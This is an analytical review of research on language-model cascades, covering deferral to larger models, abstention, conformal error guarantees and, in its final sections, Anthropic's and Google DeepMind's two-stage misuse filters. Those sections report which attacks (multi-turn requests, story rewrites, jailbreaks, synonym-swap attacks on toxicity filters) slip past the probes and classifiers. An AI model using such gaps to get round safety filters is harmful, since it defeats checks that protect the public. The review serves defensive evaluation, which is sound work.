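In *Label with Confidence*, Hovsepian, Liu and Murugesan (2024) used language models to decide whether products belong in a category, such as SIM cards or bath towels. They tested 12 such tasks with versions of Llama2-7B and Flan-UL2 trained on product data, plus Anthropic's Claude Instant. Their cascade ran the cheapest model first, then either stopped or ran another, depending on the first model's confidence score. It could also combine the models' answers by vote.

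| System | F1, compared with Llama2-7B | Cost, compared with Llama2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Vote of all three models, calibrated scores | +4.6% | 7 times |
| Cascade, uncalibrated scores | +1.6% | 1.9 times |
| Cascade, calibrated scores | +5.8% | 3.2 times |

Hovsepian and colleagues say that the cascade reduces cost by more than half. This is true compared with running all three models on every product, but the cascade costs more than three times as much as running only the cheapest model, Llama2-7B. The two larger models together cost about 6 times as much as Llama2-7B, so the more expensive one must cost between 3 and 6 times as much. The calibrated cascade might therefore save very little compared with using just that model. The study doesn't report the accuracy of either larger model on its own.

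Calibration made the cascade more accurate but raised its cost from 1.9 times that of Llama2-7B to 3.2 times, so these figures don't show how much calibration would help at a fixed cost. The accuracy gains may also be overstated, because the researchers tried up to 400 ways of grouping the confidence scores for each of several calibration methods, then reported the best result on the same data they used to choose it.

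In *Improving Cascade Routing for Structured Attribute Generation with Heterogeneous Confidence*, Mansoori, Scarinci and colleagues (2026) studied a system that fills in product details such as size or material. The model should leave a detail blank if it doesn't apply or the product description doesn't reveal it. The small model was Qwen3-4B, trained on about 9 million examples of this task, and the large one was Qwen3-235B-A22B without such training. The test set had about 408,000 examples.

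Precision is the share of a model's outputs that are correct, and recall is the share of all correct outputs that it produces. Costs are relative to the small model's cost.

| System | Precision, details | Recall, details | Precision, blanks | Recall, blanks | Deferred | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model alone | 75.5% | 67.7% | 38.8% | 57.6% | 100% | 19.8 |
| Small model alone | 79.1% | 90.2% | 88.3% | 30.6% | 0% | 1.0 |
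| Cascade, one threshold | 81.2% | 84.8% | 59.8% | 47.5% | 28.4% | 6.3 |
| Cascade, separate thresholds | 81.5% | 86.2% | 64.5% | 46.9% | 19.3% | 4.6 |

The cascade with separate thresholds costs 77% less than the large model alone. The small model alone costs 95% less than the large one and beats it on everything except finding the details that should be blank. The cascade therefore costs 4.6 times as much as the small model. The details it fills in are slightly more accurate than the small model's, and it finds more of the details that should be blank. But it also misses more of the details it could have filled in, and many more of its blanks are wrong. Whether it is worth the extra cost depends on which mistakes do the most harm in the catalogue.

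The best version of the cascade used a separate threshold for each type of detail, which cut deferral from 26.4% with a single threshold to 19.3%, without lowering precision. With a single threshold, the system could defer 48% of text details but only 15% of yes-or-no details, because the model's scores for text tend to be lower. Both cascades kept every blank from the small model, because its blanks were usually right and the confidence score was a better guide to errors in details than in blanks.

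Mansoori and colleagues calculated the costs from representative prices on Amazon's cloud service, assuming 1,000 input tokens and 20 output tokens per request. Their figures match the router formula, which leaves out the cost of running the small model on deferred products. Including it raises the cost of the best cascade only from 4.6 to 4.8, because the small model is cheap. They warn that real costs also depend on discounts, request length and how heavily the system is used. An operator who hosts both models must also pay to keep the large one ready even when few inputs reach it, so halving deferral may reduce the bill by much less than half.

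## Can one system abstain, flag attacks and use a larger model?

One system can do all three, but it can't choose between them from a single confidence score, because a low score may mean that an input is ambiguous, unfamiliar or altered. An ambiguous input should go to a person and an unfamiliar one to a larger model, while an altered one may need blocking. Systems that combine these uses therefore add a threshold, a second score or a second classifier.

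### Three comments with the same score

Suppose three comments reach the toxicity filter, and it labels each one with a score of 0.60.

- **Ambiguous:** a jab at a group of people that half of all readers would call toxic. The filter's label is "toxic".
- **Unfamiliar:** a friendly comment in a dialect that was rare in the training data. The label is again "toxic".
- **Altered:** an insult whose author swapped words for synonyms until the label became "benign".

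*Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (2022) calls an input truly ambiguous if it lacks information that even an ideal expert would need to settle on one label. The dialect comment has a clear label, but the filter was trained on too few similar comments to identify it.

An ordinary probability can be the same for both kinds of comment, so *Uncertainty-Aware Reliable Text Classification* (2021) proposes measuring conflicting evidence and missing evidence separately.

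Other checks could help to separate the three comments. The table shows what they would probably find.

| Check | Ambiguous | Unfamiliar | Altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model's answer | Unsure | Confident "benign" | Confident "toxic" |
| Filter's label after rewording | Keeps changing | Often "benign" | Usually "toxic" |
| Filter's activations | Ordinary | Unusual from the first layer | Unusual only in late layers |
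| Sensible response | Ask a person | Publish | Withhold |

Chiang and Lee (2022) reported the activation patterns in *Understanding, Detecting, and Separating Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Samples in Text Classification*. They tested BERT and RoBERTa classifiers on text from other datasets and on text altered by four synonym-swapping attacks. Activations for text from other datasets were distinctive starting at the first of the 12 layers. Activations for altered text resembled those for ordinary text until about the tenth layer, but altered text tended to get a low maximum-probability score. Their detector therefore uses activations to remove text from other datasets, then flags the remaining text with low scores as altered.

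This detector has no category for ambiguity, so it would probably treat the ambiguous comment as an attack. It would also miss many attacks that continue until the wrong label has a high score. A dialect would be harder to spot than the unfamiliar text in the experiments, which was often very different from the training data. For example, a film-review classifier was given news stories.

The larger model's answer separates the ambiguous comment from the other two, but not the attack from the ordinary mistake, since the larger model corrects the filter on both. Rewording has the same limitation. The website often doesn't need to know which comment is an attack, because if the larger model is confident that a comment is toxic, the website can withhold it whether or not somebody altered it. A separate attack detector is useful mainly for deciding whether to act against an account, and most of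 its flags will be false alarms if attacks are rare.

### Abstaining before the larger model runs

A cascade that can abstain needs a rule for when to send a question to a person instead of the larger model. Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025) use two scores in *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*. They calibrate each model's confidence on 100 labelled examples with a method that gives a range of plausible probabilities. The average is the confidence score, and the spread is the uncertainty score. A question goes to a person if the spread is large. Otherwise, it goes to the larger model if the average is low.

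However, the calibration uses only the model's raw confidence, so two inputs with the same raw confidence also get the same spread. The system would treat the three comments above alike. Telling them apart requires other information, such as the model's activations.

*Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention* (Zellinger, Liu and Thomson, 2025) applies two thresholds to the small model's score. The small model answers if the score is above the upper threshold, defers to the larger model if it is between the two, and abstains if it is below the lower one. Abstaining early saves money because the larger model is not called. The same questions tend to be hard for different models, so the small model's score helps predict when the larger one would abstain anyway. This overlap also makes the score less useful for deferral.

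In their example, the larger model would abstain on 30% of questions. The small model abstains early on a fifth of these, which is 6% of all questions. Only 80% of its early abstentions match what the larger model would have done, so it also abstains on another 1.5% of questions that the larger model would have answered. Early abstentions therefore make up 7.5% of all questions. If stopping early cuts the cost of a question by 90%, the total cost falls by 6.75%, and the abstention rate rises from 30% to 31.5%.

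Across 16 two-model cascades and six benchmarks, early abstention lowered cost by an average of 13.0% and the error rate by 5.0%, compared with letting only the larger model abstain. It also raised the abstention rate by an average of 4.1 percentage points. A combined measure of errors, cost and abstentions improved by 2.2% on average, but worsened by 2.0% on TriviaQA.

The 5.0% is a relative change, from an average error rate of 13.7% to 13.0%. If these rates are shares of all questions, as in the paper's combined measure, the system abstained on about four more questions in every 100 and avoided less than one error. It would have answered about three of those four correctly. Early abstention is therefore mainly a way to save money, and it makes sense when leaving a question unanswered does little harm. The benefit was largest when the larger model was expensive and the penalty for abstaining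 was low.

An operator can add abstention by the last model to an existing cascade, but early abstention requires access to the models inside it.

### Retrying the questions a system refused

A system can also try again after abstaining. *Post-Abstention* (Varshney and Baral, 2023) tested three ways of doing this with a very small BERT model that finds answers in a passage.

1. Reword the question ten times and combine the answers.
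2. Take the model's ten most likely answers and let a second model, trained on the first one's right and wrong answers, help choose among them.
3. Show a person the two most likely answers.

With a threshold of 0.5, the system refused 3,411 questions from SQuAD. Re-examining the ten most likely answers let it answer 1,110 of those questions. The answer stayed the same for 924 of them, and only the confidence rose. The answer changed for the other 186, and the number of right answers among them rose from 87 to 116.

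Lowering the threshold could have provided much of this extra coverage. At a threshold of 0.54, re-examination raised coverage from 62.6% to 72.4%, with an error rate of 21.8%. Lowering the threshold to reach the same coverage gave an error rate of 22.6%, so the second model reduced the error rate by 0.8 percentage points. Rewording brought almost no improvement on SQuAD, although it did better than re-examination on several datasets from other sources.

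Asking a person helped more. When the system showed a person two answers to every question where its confidence was below 0.8, the error rate over all questions fell from 34.2% to 26.3%. This result holds only if the person always picks the right answer when it is one of the two. For a toxicity filter with two labels, showing both is the same as asking the person to label the comment.

### Judges that abstain or defer, with a guarantee

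*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) combines abstention and deferral for language models that act as judges. A judge reads two answers to the same request and predicts which one most people would prefer. The cascade starts with Mistral-7B, then tries GPT-3.5, then GPT-4, and abstains if none is confident enough.

The method uses a few hundred human judgements to set the thresholds, with the same kind of bound that can guarantee a single model's error rate. An operator can require, for example, that the judges agree with people on at least 85% of the comparisons they answer, and accept a 10% chance of getting thresholds that miss this target.

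The confidence score comes from simulating a group of people. The judge answers up to five times, each time with a different set of example preferences in its prompt, and the score is the average probability of the preferred answer. Using this score instead of the plain probability lowered the ECE from 21.7 to 9.5 points and raised the AUROC from 0.64 to 0.72 for GPT-4 on one set of chatbot answers.

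On real chatbot conversations, GPT-4 agreed with people about 78% of the time when it judged every pair. With a target of 85% agreement, the cascade answered 63.2% of the pairs and used GPT-4 for 17.5% of those. It met the target in 91.0% of 1,000 random splits of the data. Setting GPT-4's threshold without a margin for sampling error met the target in only 54.4% of splits.

With five repeated answers per judge, the cascade cost 2.85 times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every pair. With a single answer per judge, it cost 0.66 times as much, and coverage fell only from 63.2% to 60.9%. With a lower target of 80%, the single-answer version covered 77.6% of the comparisons at 0.22 times the cost.

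The cascade also seems to abstain on the more ambiguous comparisons. Jung and colleagues collected three to five human judgements per comparison, and on average 90% of people agreed with the majority when the cascade answered, but only 82% did when it abstained. If the cascade abstains and one person is asked to decide, their answer may therefore reflect only one side of a real disagreement. Asking several people or using a written policy would be more reliable.

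In *From Deferral to Learning*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) set thresholds in the same way for a two-model cascade that discards a question if neither model is confident. Whenever the larger model answers, it also writes general advice for solving similar problems, which the system adds to the small model's prompt for similar questions. This reduced calls to the larger model by up to 48%. But the system sets its thresholds before it has any advice, and the proof that they remain safe assumes the advice doesn't increase the number of wrong answers the small model releases. An operator should check that assumption, since changing a prompt can invalidate a guarantee.

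### Dividing an error allowance among models

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades*, divided an overall error allowance among the models in a cascade. They measured each model's errors as a fraction of all questions, including those it doesn't answer. Only one model answers each question, so these fractions add up to the system's total error rate.

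The method chooses the allowances and thresholds on some of the labelled data, then checks each model on a separate set of n questions. If the model releases m wrong answers, it passes when

(m + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ its allowance

The added 1 in each place treats the next question as if it were an error. The system uses the cascade only if every model passes. With a total allowance of 45% on MMLU, the check gave these results:

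| Model | Allowance | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26.3% | 25.7% |
| GLM-4-9B | 13.2% | 12.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 5.5% | 2.1% |

On average, the models are guaranteed to give confident wrong answers to at most 45% of all questions. Because the limit applies to an average, an operator with an unlucky set of checking data may exceed it. The guarantee doesn't cover answers the system gives when no model is confident enough, or after a model fails the check. It also assumes that new questions resemble the checking data.

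That last assumption looks doubtful in the MMLU test. The three models together released wrong answers to about 40% of the checking questions but only 16.7% of the 300 test questions. Chance can't plausibly explain that difference, so the two sets of questions may not be comparable.

An allowance of 45% is also very loose, since the smallest model alone got only 25% of the MMLU test questions wrong. On all three datasets tested, the middle model alone was cheaper and more accurate than the cascade. Separate allowances are most clearly useful for identifying which model causes a failure. When the total allowance was 30%, for example, the two smaller models failed and the largest passed.

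### Misuse filters that pass on suspected harm

AI companies use two-stage filters to stop chatbots from giving dangerous help. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter from Anthropic for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A small probe reads the chatbot's activations as it writes and estimates whether the exchange is harmful. If the estimate is above a threshold, a separate language model reads the exchange, and a weighted average of the two scores determines whether the system refuses.

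The probe passes on every exchange it scores as suspicious, not just those where its confidence is low. If the probe is 99% sure that an exchange is harmful, the exchange goes to the second classifier, whereas a confidence-based cascade would accept the probe's answer and refuse at once. Because the second classifier checks every suspicious exchange, the probe can use a low threshold without causing many refusals.

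The table compares this filter with earlier versions. A serious vulnerability is an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous test questions.

| System | Relative computation | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks of prompt and reply | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both together | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
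| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The final version needs about a fortieth of the computation of the single classifier, mainly because the probe reuses activations that the chatbot has already computed. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe passed on about 5.5% of exchanges for a second check, and the filter refused 0.05% of all exchanges. Some of the refused requests may have been harmful, so 0.05% is an upper limit on wrongful refusals rather than a measured false-alarm rate.

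Testers spent about 1,736 hours attacking the final version and found one serious vulnerability in roughly 198,000 attempts. Nobody found an attack that got detailed answers to all eight questions, although expert testers outside the main programme did find attacks on the two-classifier version that worked on all the questions. The final version's lower vulnerability rate is weak evidence that the probe made the filter safer, because testers would still find at most one vulnerability about half the time if the final version were as vulnerable as the two-classifier version.

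*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's filter for cyberattack requests, which sets two thresholds on a probe's estimate of harm. The system allows prompts below the lower threshold and flags those above the upper one. It sends prompts in between, where the probe's confidence is low, to a language model. The table gives the error rates of the probe and of Gemini 2.5 Flash when each works alone.

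| Type of error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding prompts flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attack requests missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks spread over several messages missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

Passing 8% of prompts from the first-stage classifier to Flash gave a lower overall error than using either alone. Neither is better at everything, which helps explain why combining them works. A cascade could also beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. The overall error weights false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks, and the uncertainty in these comparisons is large.

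The two designs differ when the probe classifies a harmless prompt as an attack with high confidence. Google's cascade flags the prompt without a second check, while Anthropic's filter would check it again. In both, an attack that the probe classifies as harmless with high confidence never reaches the stronger model. Kramár and colleagues used their findings to deploy probes in Gemini, but they say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.
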